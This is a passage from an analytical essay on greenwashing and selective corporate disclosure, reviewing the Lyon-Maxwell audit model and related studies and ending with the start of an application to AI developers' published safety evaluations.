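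A clean score is also an odd measure of exposure to scrutiny, since a company may have no controversies because nobody is watching it. In these data, larger companies tend to have worse scores. The paper controls for size, but it has no direct measure of activist campaigns or false accusations. It proposes adding news about activism and interviews with executives in future work. Some companies with extensive programmes do seem to publicise them less than expected, but the data can't show that they do so from fear of a wrong verdict.

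*An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing* gives more direct evidence of this fear, though not of who feels it most. It combines data on 300 hotels with interviews of 16 marketers in service businesses. The marketers said they feared accusations of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices. But greenhushing was especially common among the less sustainable hotels, whereas the models predict it among firms with good reputations. The marketers' lack of confidence may explain the difference, since a hotel that doubts its own record may also doubt that it would pass an inspection.

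Firms' more recent silence may have another cause. Trellis' *Why 2025 was the year of greenhushing* (2025) reports a survey of 75 firms in which 85% had kept or expanded their sustainability programmes and only 16% had publicly reaffirmed them. It attributes the silence partly to the new US administration and to legal attacks. A firm that fears a hostile government has reason to hide even a flawless record, however accurate activists are.

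### Outsiders who publish what they find

Activists, journalists and analysts can also publish facts about a firm without punishing it. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, add such an outsider to Dye's model, in which investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any news. Their main example is a financial analyst. The outsider may discover the same fact as the manager and, if so, always publishes it.

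The effect on the firm depends on whether outsiders mostly find what the manager already knows. Let g₁ be the chance that they find the fact when the manager knows it, and g₀ the chance when the manager doesn't. Firms disclose less than they would without outsiders if the ratio

(1−g₀)/(1−g₁)

is above 1, and more if it is below 1.

This is because what investors conclude when nobody publishes anything depends on what outsiders can find. If outsiders rely on leaks, they can expose a manager who is hiding something, but they have nothing to find when the manager is ignorant. The absence of a leak therefore makes a silent firm look more innocent, and managers can hide more. If outsiders mostly find things the manager doesn't know, they reveal facts about many firms whose managers are ignorant. The remaining silent firms then look more suspicious, and managers hide less.

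The earlier example from Dye's model, with values from 0 to 100 and half of all managers informed, can show the size of the effect.

| What outsiders find | Value below which informed managers stay silent | Average squared gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 572 |
| Half of what managers know, and nothing else | 45 | 505 |
| Half of what managers don't know, and nothing else | 37 | 335 |

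Frenkel and colleagues prove that, in their model, leaks always make managers disclose less but still leave investors better informed overall. Only managers whose firms are worth close to the price of a silent firm stop disclosing because of the leaks, so investors barely misprice those firms. The leaks also correct some large pricing errors about much worse firms. An activist who published only the bad news from such leaks would have the same effect on managers, because firms with good news publish it themselves.

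Outsiders rarely learn the results of clinical trials or drilling before the manager does, but they may be first to learn about market conditions or new regulations. Frenkel and colleagues cite studies in which firms published more of their own earnings forecasts when brokerage mergers and closures left them with fewer analysts. This suggests that analysts mostly find what managers already know.

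The outsiders in this model do not punish anyone, but Frenkel and colleagues also consider a firm that is penalized when an outsider publishes something the firm had not disclosed. The more likely investors think it is that the firm knew, the larger the penalty. Firms then disclose more, but some concealment remains however large the penalty is. As fewer firms hide bad news, investors increasingly assume that an exposed firm did not know, so the penalty shrinks.

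That result holds only if outsiders sometimes find facts the firm did not know, a condition their proof omits. If outsiders can find only what the firm knew, every exposure proves concealment, and a large enough penalty stops the firm from concealing. Lyon and Maxwell's audit has the same effect because it establishes what the manager knew. An activist who can show only that a river is polluted has less leverage over the firm than one who has its internal measurements.

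Outsiders who are sometimes wrong do less to inform the public. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models investors who receive a report that may be accurate or pure noise, and who can't tell which. Managers withhold more than they would if everyone knew the report was noise. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports a laboratory test of a related situation, in which the audience did not always draw the right conclusion from silence. People disclosed less when the outside signal was more favourable, and the audience could end up knowing less than it would have with no signal. The loss of information was greatest when the signal was moderately accurate, which was enough to sway the audience but not enough to make up for the disclosures it had displaced.

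### Attention, donations and the choice of target

Campaign groups need publicity and money, and some may care more about these than about what firms publish. This does not in itself undermine Lyon and Maxwell's results, because a firm responds to how likely a campaign is and how much it would lose from one, whatever the activist's motives. In the extension with costly audits, the activist's benefit b can consist entirely of donations.

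The motive does affect whether the activist would promise to audit. In the example above, keeping the promise would take one extra audit for each additional firm that disclosed more. A group that wants disclosure might think this worthwhile, but a group that raises money by exposing firms would gain nothing from it.

An activist who gains equally from every exposure does best to audit the firms most likely to be hiding something, which are those with poor prospects and good knowledge of their own records. When such a firm has r = 0.5 and learns 80% of outcomes, up to two thirds of the lone successes it reports could hide a failure. These are also the firms that respond to pressure by disclosing more, so a self-interested activist would choose much the same targets as one who wanted openness.

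A company's fame can make the activist's interests differ from the public's. Campaigns against well-known companies get more press coverage, and a company that advertises a green reputation makes a better story. If exposing such a company is worth 10c and exposing an obscure one only 5c, the activist will audit both, including firms with good prospects that it would otherwise have ignored. Some of those firms will stop publishing. LSE Business Review's *Strategic silence* describes companies that kept quiet about their environmental achievements to avoid accusations of hypocrisy.

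The most damaging case is an activist who profits from an accusation whether or not it is true. Such an activist has no reason to pay for an audit. Evidence from finance suggests that an audience may not correct this problem. Frenkel and colleagues cite a study of people who give investment tips on the social network StockTwits, in which the 56% whose advice did worse than the market had more followers than the 28% whose advice was good. Environmental groups, however, have longer-lived reputations to protect than most people posting stock tips, and donors may drop a group that repeatedly gets its facts wrong.

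An activist who wants more disclosure can reduce the harm from mistakes by also publishing the audits that find nothing. In the example with b = 5c, investors discount a weaker firm that reports a lone success to 1.4, because one in five such firms is hiding a failure. Publishing an audit that found nothing would raise an honest firm's value to 1.5. Activists could also investigate things that firms have not measured, such as the water downstream of a plant, since such discoveries make other firms' silence look worse. Leaked documents make other firms' silence look better, but they may be the only proof that a company knew.

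## Whether the threat changes conduct as well as disclosure

Lyon and Maxwell hold performance fixed, so their model can't show whether an audit threat makes firms cleaner. Other economists let the firm choose how much good it does as well as how it presents itself. In some of their models outside pressure makes firms cleaner, but in others it stops firms from misleading people and leaves them doing less for the environment.

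### Good works done for show

*Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) models customers who will pay more for products from firms they think are socially responsible. Some firms are responsible, meaning they care about the social good as well as profit, and the rest care only about profit. Customers can't tell which kind they are buying from, and they see only some of what a firm does. A cruise passenger, for example, might see the ship's solar panels but not the fuel it burns. Transparency in this model is the share of a firm's activities that customers can see.

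Customers don't pay more for work they can't see. A responsible firm does as much of this hidden work as its own values justify, and a profit-seeker does none. But a profit-seeker may copy a responsible firm's visible work to charge the higher price, which Wu and colleagues call greenwashing. This resembles greenwash in Lyon and Maxwell's sense, because the visible work is real and the firm keeps quiet about the rest, but here the imitator has to do some good to mislead anyone.

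In this example, a responsible firm would choose to spend 100 on social and environmental work, spread evenly over its activities, and customers would pay 80 extra to a firm they knew to be responsible. Three quarters of firms are responsible, and costs rise with the square of effort. The formulas in the paper's online appendix give the results below. The last column measures the good done, on a scale where a responsible firm's ordinary programme scores 100.

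| Share of activities customers can see | Spending by a responsible firm | Spending by a profit-seeker | Average spending | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 visible, 85 hidden | 15 visible | 79 | 79 |
| 40% | 80 visible, 60 hidden | None | 105 | 87 |
| 60% | 80 visible, 40 hidden | None | 90 | 82 |
| 80% | 80 visible, 20 hidden | None | 75 | 75 |

At 15% transparency, a profit-seeker can spend 15 to copy everything customers see. Customers know that a quarter of the firms are imitators, so they pay only 60 extra, but copying is still profitable. A responsible firm could deter imitators by spending 80 on its few visible activities, which would make copying cost as much as the whole reward, but it prefers to tolerate them.

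Once customers can see more than 20% of activities, the responsible firm prefers to spend the 80. The imitators give up, and at first the responsible firms' extra visible work more than replaces what the imitators did. As transparency rises further, the visible part of an ordinary programme costs more to copy, so the responsible firm needs less extra spending to stand out. At 80% transparency, it needs none. By then greenwash has disappeared, along with the work that firms did to imitate or to avoid being imitated, and firms do slightly less good on average than they did at 15%.

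In general, the upper threshold is R/C, where R is the reward for being thought responsible and C is the cost of a responsible firm's ordinary programme. With these costs, the lower threshold is

(R/C)(1 − √(1−p))²,

where p is the share of firms that are responsible.

### When a firm can't afford to stand out

The loss is larger if responsible firms have limited budgets. If customers can see 40% of activities and a firm can spend at most 90, standing out would still cost 80 and leave only 10 for hidden work. The responsible firm prefers to spread its money evenly and tolerate imitators, and the average benefit is 81. If the budget rises to 100, the responsible firm is just willing to stand out. It spends 80 on visible work and cuts its hidden work from 54 to 20, and the imitators stop altogether. The average benefit falls to 68, even though responsible firms are spending more.

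This is how a bigger budget can make society worse off in the model. Wu and colleagues find that stronger bargaining power for customers can do the same. If customers keep part of the premium, copying is less profitable, so the imitators drop out and stop doing the visible work.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that firms' motives are fixed. Under that assumption, transparency can reveal which firms are responsible without making any more of them so, and a profit-seeker does no hidden work however much customers can see. *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility* instead lets the number of firms in a market's responsible segment vary, and finds that the number is higher in more transparent markets. Wu and colleagues also consider a version of their model that rewards firms partly for what they do, whatever their motives. Profit-seekers who stop imitating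 responsible firms then reduce their visible work but don't abandon it, though society can still be worse off when transparency ends the imitation.

### Rivals and advertising

An imitator in this model has to do real work, but advertising can be a cheaper way to look responsible. *Greenwashing Under Competition* models a market where a profit-seeking firm competes with a responsible one and can mislead customers by either route. It calls visible investment for show "action-based" greenwashing and advertising "message-based" greenwashing. The distinction matters for conduct because a token investment at least does some good.

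The outcome depends on how strongly advertising influences customers. If the influence is strong, the profit-seeker greenwashes. If it is moderate, the responsible firm overinvests to make imitation unattractive. If it is weak, the two firms behave differently without the responsible firm needing to overinvest. When transparency is high, stronger advertising can increase total responsible activity and social welfare.

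Competition matters most when transparency is low and the profit-seeking firm is most eager to greenwash. Greenwashing persists when competition is weak, but under intense competition the responsible firm overinvests to prevent it, presumably because an imitator would take more of its customers. As in the model without rivals, the good results depend on at least one firm that values the work for its own sake and will pay to distinguish itself.

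### Investors who punish exposed exaggeration

*Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) adds a penalty for being caught, which neither of these models includes. A firm in the model has a true environmental value, which it can raise by investing in greener operations. Investors see only a rating agency's score, which the firm can also raise by communicating, whether or not it has improved. A firm greenwashes in this model when it communicates more than it greens while its score is already at or above its true environmental value. This definition is broader than selective disclosure.

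The agency gradually corrects errors in the score at a rate a. Controversies also bring the score closer to the truth. They occur λ times a year on average, and each exposes an average share b of the remaining error. Investors accept lower returns from firms with high scores, so these firms can raise money more cheaply, but investors demand higher returns from firms whose scores a recent controversy has shown to be wrong.

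A firm greenwashes if

(unit cost of greening) / (unit cost of communication) > (a + bλ)/δ,

where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. For example, suppose the agency corrects errors at 20% a year and a controversy exposes half of the remaining error every five years on average. An exaggeration then fades at 30% a year, whereas a real improvement takes time to show up in the score but lasts. If the firm discounts the future at 5%, a unit of greening is worth six times as much to it as a unit of communication. The firm greenwashes if greening costs more than six times as much.

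The penalty does not appear in this condition, so no penalty, however harsh, ends greenwashing completely. This is because the model's penalty grows with the square of the exposed error, so a small initial exaggeration draws almost no penalty. Lyon and Maxwell's penalty is the same for every greenwasher, so it can stop the practice.

A harsher penalty reduces greenwashing and increases greening. But the marginal costs of greening and communication always add up to the same total, which depends on investors' taste for green firms and not on the penalty. The penalty can therefore only shift effort from communication to greening. If greening costs ten times as much as communication in the example, an unlimited penalty would eliminate nearly all the exaggeration but raise greening by only 6%.

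Cartellier and colleagues describe even a small penalty as having a significant effect on greening, but their formulas limit that effect. In their central calibration, firms stop greenwashing once greening costs less than 5.7 times as much as communication, which implies that no penalty could raise average greening by more than about 18%. Investors who want cleaner firms have more to gain from putting more weight on the scores, since greening rises in proportion to that preference, although greenwashing also rises.

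Chen (2023) is more pessimistic about the effect of investors' environmental preferences. When managers can easily manipulate their disclosures, investors who care more about the environment induce more greenwashing. They then trust and reward green claims less, so green investment can fall. Cartellier and colleagues attribute the difference in conclusions to the fact that greenwashing hurts every company in Chen's model, whereas in their own model investors punish the particular firm that a controversy exposes.

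Their simulations also suggest that the effect of exposure depends on its source. Better rating agencies reduce greenwashing when investors impose no penalty, but add little once the penalty is substantial. Controversies that are more frequent or reveal more strengthen the penalty, because investors apply it only when a controversy breaks out. But after each one, the firm greenwashes more for a time, because its score has fallen and investors have less exaggeration to punish. If investors judge firms only against their peers, firms put less into both greenwashing and greening.

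### The evidence on 3,769 companies

Cartellier and colleagues test part of the model using data on 3,769 companies from December 2015 to December 2022. The data are monthly scores that the firm Covalence compiles from published news. Nobody can observe greenwashing directly, so they take each company's environmental reputation, remove the part that controversies explain, and treat changes in the remainder as communication.

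Average communication was positive in 98.8% of months. Companies cut back their communication when their environmental scores rose. The monthly flow fell by about 0.12 points for each extra point on the score, and by more among the greenest companies. In the model, firms respond to their scores this way only if they expect a penalty for misrating, so the result gives some support to the idea that they expect one.

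The study only weakly supports the claim about conduct. It does not measure how harshly investors punished each company or how much each company invested in greening, so it can't show that one affected the other. A company might also talk less after a good month because it has already announced its news, and positive communication could be honest. The inference that many companies greenwash because claims are easy to make and outsiders know little is reasonable, but it assumes much of what the model was meant to explain.

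### Three senses of discipline

The claim that scrutiny "disciplines" firms may mean that fewer firms publicize good news while withholding bad news, that the public learns more, or that firms behave better. In Cartellier and colleagues' model, a harsher penalty has all three effects. In Wu and colleagues' model, however, customers can learn exactly which firms are socially responsible even as the firms do less good.

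A threat can also reduce greenwash without achieving either of the other aims. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the stronger firm's activities succeed 80% of the time, and its manager learns half of the outcomes. Suppose the manager could also repair any failure he knows about before he reports, an option that is not in their paper. A repair costs 0.6, and a success is worth 1 more than a failure. The manager still cares only about the share price just after his report, so he may refuse a repair that adds more to the firm's value than it costs.

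| Threat | What a firm with a mixed record does | Expected disclosures | Average squared gap between price and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (η = 0.25) | Greenwashes | 0.80 | 0.107 |
| Heavy (η = 1), with no wrongful campaigns | Repairs the failure and reports two successes | 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Heavy (η = 1), with frequent wrongful campaigns | Says nothing and repairs nothing | 0.32 | 0.130 |

Under the mild threat, greenwash is worth 1.42 to a manager with a mixed record. A repair would give him two successes to report, worth 2, but leave him with only 1.40 after its cost, so he greenwashes instead. The heavy threat rules out greenwash. If activists never accuse honest firms, silence is worth only 1.33, less than the repair, so he makes the repair and the threat achieves all three aims.

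In the last row, a firm that honestly reports its only known success loses an average of 0.6 to wrongful campaigns. That is enough to keep such firms silent, which raises the value of silence to 1.52. A manager with a mixed record now does better to hide among them than to pay for the repair. No firm greenwashes, but the failure remains, and investors see fewer facts and price firms less accurately than under the mild threat.

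The cost of the repair also matters. If it were 1.2 instead of 0.6, the manager would not pay it under any of these threats. Even if activists never accused an honest firm, he would stay silent and the firm's conduct would not improve.

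## Evidence from environmental disclosure

Greenwash, as Lyon and Maxwell define it, depends on what a manager knew and left out. Outsiders can usually see only what the company published and, sometimes, how it performed. Researchers who test the models therefore have to build a proxy for greenwash, and some of their findings depend as much on the proxy as on what the companies did.

### Comparing claims with performance

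Claims in the US Department of Energy's voluntary register of greenhouse gas reductions can be checked almost directly, because the electric utilities that used it also had to report their fuel consumption to a federal regulator. A corporate officer signed the fuel reports and an independent accountant certified them. Kim and Lyon used these reports to calculate the actual emissions of 54 utilities between 1995 and 2003. Power plants had no viable way to capture carbon at the time, so all the carbon in their fuel was released into the air.

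Kim and Lyon scored each utility in each year by subtracting its actual emissions reduction from its reported reduction, then dividing the result by the reported reduction. A utility that reports a cut of 100 tonnes scores zero if its emissions fell by 100 tonnes, 1.5 if they rose by 50, and −0.5 if they fell by 150.

Joining the register did not mean that a utility was cutting its emissions either. An earlier paper by Kim and Lyon (2011) showed that participants' emissions rose while utilities that stayed out cut theirs.

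The participants almost certainly knew their total emissions, since they bought the fuel. In the Lyon-Maxwell model, if investors know that firms are this well informed, even a weak threat makes a firm with a mixed record disclose it in full. Many participants still overstated their reductions, which suggests either that they expected almost no penalty or that readers of the register were less sceptical than the model assumes.

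Kim and Lyon find that growing utilities were more likely to overstate their reductions, and argue that such firms need regulators' goodwill to expand. But growth would raise the score even if utilities' reporting habits never changed. If a project saves 100 tonnes and new demand adds 150, a truthful report on the project gives a score of 1.5, but without the new demand it would give zero. The finding therefore can't show that growing utilities are more inclined to hide rising emissions.

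Most industries have no such pair of records, so researchers often fall back on ratings. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) shows how much the findings can depend on the choice of rating. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki studied 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industrials and utilities, using 2023 data. They measured talk by the climate score from CDP (formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project), a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies. They compared this score with each company's emissions intensity and treated a high score combined with high emissions as greenwashing.

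On this measure, membership of a flagship stock index was the strongest predictor of greenwashing. Replacing the CDP score with an environmental score from the data company LSEG eliminated the effect of index membership, even though the companies were the same. Companies that used more renewable energy still greenwashed less, but this result is partly built into the measure, because renewable energy can lower the emissions that the score is compared with.

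Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki chose their statistical model from 421 candidates, so chance findings are more likely than their significance levels imply. The sensitivity to ratings is unsurprising because, as they note, the correlation between different agencies' environmental, social and governance ratings is often below 0.60, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

A measure of this kind can also count full disclosure as greenwash. CDP gives credit for reporting emissions, so a heavy emitter that reports every tonne can score high on disclosure and low on performance. In the Lyon-Maxwell model, the same company would be an example of full disclosure, which is the opposite of greenwash.

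### Whether scrutiny reduces greenwash

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) uses a measure much closer to the model, covering 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. The research firm Trucost listed the environmental indicators relevant to each company, such as particular pollutants, and estimated the cost of the damage associated with each indicator. The paper calculates selective disclosure as the share of these indicators that the company published minus the share of its total damage that the published indicators represent.

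The examples below show how the score works. The first three come from Marquis and Toffel's working paper. In the second and third, a company causes $300,000 of damage through greenhouse gases and $700,000 through arsenic.

| What the company publishes | Share of indicators | Share of damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A railway publishes 22 of 27 indicators and omits some of the worst | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
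| Greenhouse gases but not arsenic | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Arsenic but not greenhouse gases | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Companies that did more environmental damage had lower selective disclosure scores. In the working paper *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that a company that did roughly eight times as much damage as another scored about 0.10 lower, after controlling for sales, industry and other differences. That is a large effect, nearly half the standard deviation of 0.23. They interpret it as the result of scrutiny. Although poor performers may have more to gain from greenwash, more people are watching them.

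One reason to be careful with this result is that Trucost estimated damage from each company's revenue in each of 464 industries. A steelmaker with unusually clean furnaces would therefore get the same estimate as a dirty rival with the same revenue. This makes the estimate a poor measure of performance, but it is a reasonable stand-in for r, the success rate that outsiders expect before they read anything, and r is what matters in the Lyon-Maxwell model.

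A more serious problem is that two companies can make the same disclosure and get very different scores. Suppose each has 20 indicators and publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions. If greenhouse gases cause 80% of the first company's damage, it scores 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75. If they cause 10% of the second company's damage, it scores −0.05, so the first looks far more candid. Marquis and Toffel give steel and cement as industries where greenhouse gases cause most of the damage, and both industries also do a lot of damage overall. The controls for industry are fairly broad, so they may not remove the problem.

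The average score was −0.10, so the typical company's disclosures covered a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. Much of the variation in these data is therefore between companies that published their main pollutant and companies that published little or nothing. This pattern is quite different from that of a firm advertising trivial successes to hide a large failure.

The study's direct measures of scrutiny have weaker effects. Neither the number of environmental groups per million people in a company's home country nor civil liberties affected candour on average, but both slightly strengthened the link between damage and candour. When the density of environmental groups is one standard deviation higher, the effect of damage on the score grows from 0.103 to 0.119.

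The largest difference between countries came from globalisation, measured by an index that includes trade, tourism and internet access. A rise of one standard deviation in the index lowered the score by about 0.10. Marquis and Toffel treat this as the spread of international norms of transparency, which they distinguish from the threat of exposure. However, the effect lost statistical significance when they handled missing data differently.

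An earlier version, *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), covered 4,484 companies in 38 countries and tested different hypotheses, about how visible companies are. In that version, well-known companies greenwashed less only where civil society could scrutinise them. The hypotheses about scrutiny have changed more between versions than the finding that companies especially open to environmental criticism disclose less selectively, so that finding deserves more confidence.

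### Whether pressure opens up likely poor performers

Shareholders can press a company for information by filing a resolution for its annual meeting. *Responding to public and private politics* (Reid and Toffel, 2009) found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate strategies after shareholders filed resolutions against them or against others in their industry. Threats of state regulation had a similar effect, even when they concerned other industries. Many of the targets were heavy polluters. Conner, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, lists Dow Chemical, ExxonMobil and four other companies that received environmental resolutions between 2004 and 2006 and then shared data with CDP.

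This seems to match Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that pressure makes firms with poor prospects more open, but the pressure was different. A resolution that demands information puts pressure on silent firms, whereas Lyon and Maxwell's activist leaves them alone. A company could also answer a questionnaire but omit its worst results.

Shareholders may also target companies that were about to disclose anyway. Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2019), in *Shareholder Activism and Firms’ Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, address this by studying waves of proposals, in which an investor sends the same proposal to every company in a portfolio instead of singling one out. Environmental proposals still led companies to disclose more about their exposure to climate risks, especially when the proposals came from institutional investors with long horizons. The method is a clear improvement,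 but an investor who cares about the climate may hold shares in companies that are unusually willing to listen.

Flammer and colleagues also find that companies that disclosed after such proposals achieved higher valuations. This is hard to reconcile with the Lyon-Maxwell model, where the share price of the weaker firm in the earlier examples falls from 1.33 to 1 when it stops greenwashing a mixed record and discloses it in full. If disclosure raised the price, a manager who cared about the price would have disclosed without a proposal.

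Flammer and colleagues suggest that managers give too much weight to the short-term costs of disclosure, and that some may not know about the risks until shareholders raise them and prompt an assessment. If so, the proposals would raise θ in the model, the share of outcomes the manager learns, as well as making silence less attractive.

More recent evidence on investor pressure is less encouraging. Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, studied how Climate Action 100+, the world's largest climate-related investor coalition, affected the climate disclosure, carbon intensity and emission targets of the companies on its list. The coalition influenced only emission targets, and only among a subgroup of companies that it had chosen at its discretion. He found no effect on companies outside the list, whereas Reid and Toffel reported spillovers.

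Many large emitters were already publishing climate data when the coalition began work, so it may have had less left to make them disclose. The coalition may also have selected companies that were ready to set a target. A target is also a promise rather than the verifiable disclosure in the model.

Oil spills provide a different kind of test because they bring sudden attention to companies whose own conduct has not changed. *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill* (Patten, 1992) found that other American oil companies put more environmental information in their annual reports after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. The increase was larger among bigger companies and among part-owners of the consortium that operated the Alaskan pipeline.

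These companies were in a suspect industry, and they published more when the public became more suspicious. But petrol prices also rose sharply after the spill, as Patten and Nance point out in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*. The companies faced public anger while their product was selling for more, so they had reasons other than public suspicion to explain themselves.

*Oil company annual report disclosure responses to the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill* examines the annual reports of the six largest oil companies other than BP and finds that all six increased their environmental disclosures after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, with positive disclosures increasing the most. Some of the positive disclosures may have described real safety improvements. But a company that mainly adds good news has not moved towards full disclosure, and a researcher who only counted pages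 would miss this.

### Whether scrutiny silences good performers

In *Strategic silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2018) studied companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which is meant to identify leaders in sustainability. They searched company reports and press releases from 1999 to 2014 for mentions of membership. Companies that had recently suffered an environmental embarrassment, such as an oil spill or a lawsuit, were less likely to mention their membership. For example, the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices belonged to the index for 14 consecutive years and publicised this in all but two, when it was fighting a lawsuit over its plan to build a campus on environmentally sensitive land.

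Carlos and Lewis attribute this silence to fear of being called hypocrites, but a company in the middle of a lawsuit might also say less on its lawyers' advice. The overall share of members that publicised their status rose from 15% in 1999 to 78% in 2014, which Carlos and Lewis attribute to the index becoming better known.

The companies in this study resemble Lyon and Maxwell's firms with good prospects and mixed records, except that their failures, such as oil spills and lawsuits, were already public. In the model, a firm whose failure everyone knows about would gain from announcing its success and would have no audit to fear, because it has nothing left to hide. These companies kept quiet anyway. They seem to have feared punishment for boasting while people remembered their failure, which is a broader rule than that of Lyon and Maxwell's activist, who punishes firms for announcing a success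 while hiding a failure.

Some companies play down good results because of their shareholders. Kim and Lyon cite studies in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emission cuts. If investors see a cut as wasted money, what Lyon and Maxwell call a success lowers the share price. Kim and Lyon's own results fit this explanation. Utilities were more likely to understate their reductions after their state opened its electricity market to competition, which left them more exposed to investors. This was especially so when their profits were low.

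Kim and Lyon measured outside scrutiny by the environmental voting records of a state's members of Congress, the number of residents in the Sierra Club (a large environmental group), and the number of enforcement actions by environmental regulators. They found that scrutiny weakened the effect of growth on overstatement and the effect of low profits on understatement. In this study, scrutiny brought reports closer to the truth in both directions and did not make utilities with good results more modest about them.

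That study includes only utilities that joined the register, so it can't show which utilities did not report at all. Kim and Lyon (2011) found that utilities were less likely to join if they were headquartered in states with a higher density of Sierra Club members. Since the utilities outside the register were the ones whose emissions fell, this is some of the better evidence that scrutiny discourages good performers from disclosing. But states with many environmentalists may also have stricter rules, which could cut emissions and leave utilities with less reason to join a voluntary programme.

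Canada has since tried much harsher pressure. In June 2024 it amended its Competition Act to require companies making claims about the environmental benefits of their business to have adequate and proper substantiation, based on an internationally recognised methodology. The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands producers, responded by removing the content of its website. In November 2025 the government said it would withdraw parts of the new provisions because they were creating uncertainty for investment.

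The removals show that a legal threat can silence companies quickly, but not what the companies were hiding, if anything. The Canadian rule places the burden of proof on the company, so a firm with a true claim and no accepted way to prove it has as much reason to delete the claim as a firm that knows of a failure. When the model is extended to include wrongful accusations, fear of an undeserved penalty also silences honest firms.

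### Whether audiences distrust silence

How much a company gains by keeping quiet depends on how people interpret its silence, which laboratory experiments can test with fewer complications. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when the guess was accurate.

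By the unravelling argument, only a player with the lowest number should keep quiet, and even that player gains nothing by it. In practice, players revealed high numbers and often withheld low ones. The guessers didn't distrust silence enough, so they guessed too high on average. They became more sceptical when they learned the true number after every round.

Shoppers and small investors rarely get such prompt feedback. A company's undisclosed failure may come to light years later or never, so people have little chance to learn how much to distrust a gap in its report. The guesser's task in the experiment was also easier, because the guesser knew the other player had seen the number. A real audience has to consider that the company may not have measured its emissions.

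If audiences are this trusting, an audit threat would silence more firms than the Lyon-Maxwell model predicts, as happened in the earlier example where half the investors inferred nothing from silence.

### Which findings favour the audit model

Several of these findings fit the Lyon-Maxwell model but also fit rival models. Companies in dirty industries disclose less selectively, as the model predicts for firms with poor prospects under pressure. Suspicion also leads firms to disclose more in Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's model. The pattern could even arise without any activist, because a firm with few successes has less good news to select from.

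The evidence on shareholder resolutions fits models in which firms are penalised for silence better than it fits Lyon and Maxwell's model. The effect of threatened state regulation is what Suijs and Wielhouwer would expect from firms trying to forestall new rules. After the Gulf spill, oil companies mostly added good news to their disclosures, which is hard to explain with a model in which a firm's main risk comes from boasting.

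Lyon and Maxwell hoped their model would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether cleaner companies disclose more. They report that Patten, and later Cho and Patten, found more disclosure among companies with high toxic emissions relative to sales, while Clarkson and colleagues found more among companies with low emissions relative to sales. But the studies counted different kinds of disclosure, which is a simpler explanation than activist pressure. According to Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, Clarkson and colleagues found a positive link between environmental performance and disclosure only for hard, verifiable information, and the link was ambiguous or reversed for discretionary narrative.

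The findings on silence distinguish the models better. In Sinclair-Desgagné and Gozlan's model, a firm under suspicion has the most reason to publish evidence in its favour. In the 2026 greenhushing paper, firms likewise keep quiet when they have little left to prove. By contrast, the companies that Carlos and Lewis studied stopped mentioning a favourable fact after a spill or a lawsuit, when they had a great deal to prove. This supports Lyon and Maxwell's premise that boasting can be riskier than silence, but not their mechanism, in which the risk comes from an audit that uncovers a hidden failure.

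The model's most distinctive prediction is that the same pressure should lead firms with poor prospects to disclose more and firms with good prospects to stay silent. None of these studies tests this directly, but the working paper by Marquis and Toffel contains a hint. They estimate that when the density of environmental groups rises by one standard deviation, the selective disclosure score falls by 0.014 for a company that does much more damage than average and rises by 0.018 for one that does much less. The estimates for civil liberties show the same pattern.

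The rise among cleaner companies could mean that they greenwash more, which no version of the Lyon-Maxwell model predicts. It could also mean that they have stopped publishing anything, since a company that published only its main pollutant moves up from a negative score to zero when it goes silent. The score can't distinguish these explanations, and both changes are small enough to be chance. But Marquis and Toffel got nearly identical results when they excluded the silent companies, which makes silence the less likely explanation. A more direct test would be to check whether cleaner companies were more likely to publish nothing in countries with more environmental groups.

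The Canadian law may allow a better test, because it has a known starting date and a partial reversal. A researcher could sort companies by how well outsiders had expected them to perform, using expectations from before June 2024, and record whether each then published its failures, deleted its successes or changed nothing. If the Lyon-Maxwell model is right, companies expected to perform badly should mostly have added bad news, and those expected to perform well should mostly have deleted good news. If both kinds deleted their claims, the cost of proving a true claim would explain the deletions better than fear of an audit.

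## AI developers' safety claims in terms of the model

An AI developer's safety record is harder to determine than a utility's carbon emissions, which anyone can calculate from the amount of coal it burned. The safety record consists of tests the company mostly designs and runs itself and safeguards that outsiders may never see. Developers report part of this record in system cards, documents published with an AI model that describe its evaluations and safeguards. Many also publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will assess and limit severe risks. Lyon and Maxwell's model deals with verifiable facts, so it fits system cards better than frameworks, which are mostly promises.

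| In the model | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Success or failure | A safety test that the AI passed or failed, or a safeguard that held or broke |
| u − d | How much more people value the developer if they know a test went well than if they know it went badly |
| r | The chance that outsiders give any one test of going well, before they read the system card |
| θ | The chance that the developer has run a given test and understood the result |
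| α | The chance that an outsider proves the developer withheld a failure and makes it pay |
| P | The cost of that exposure in lost customers, staff or investors, or in legal penalties |

### A system card with one pass and one failure

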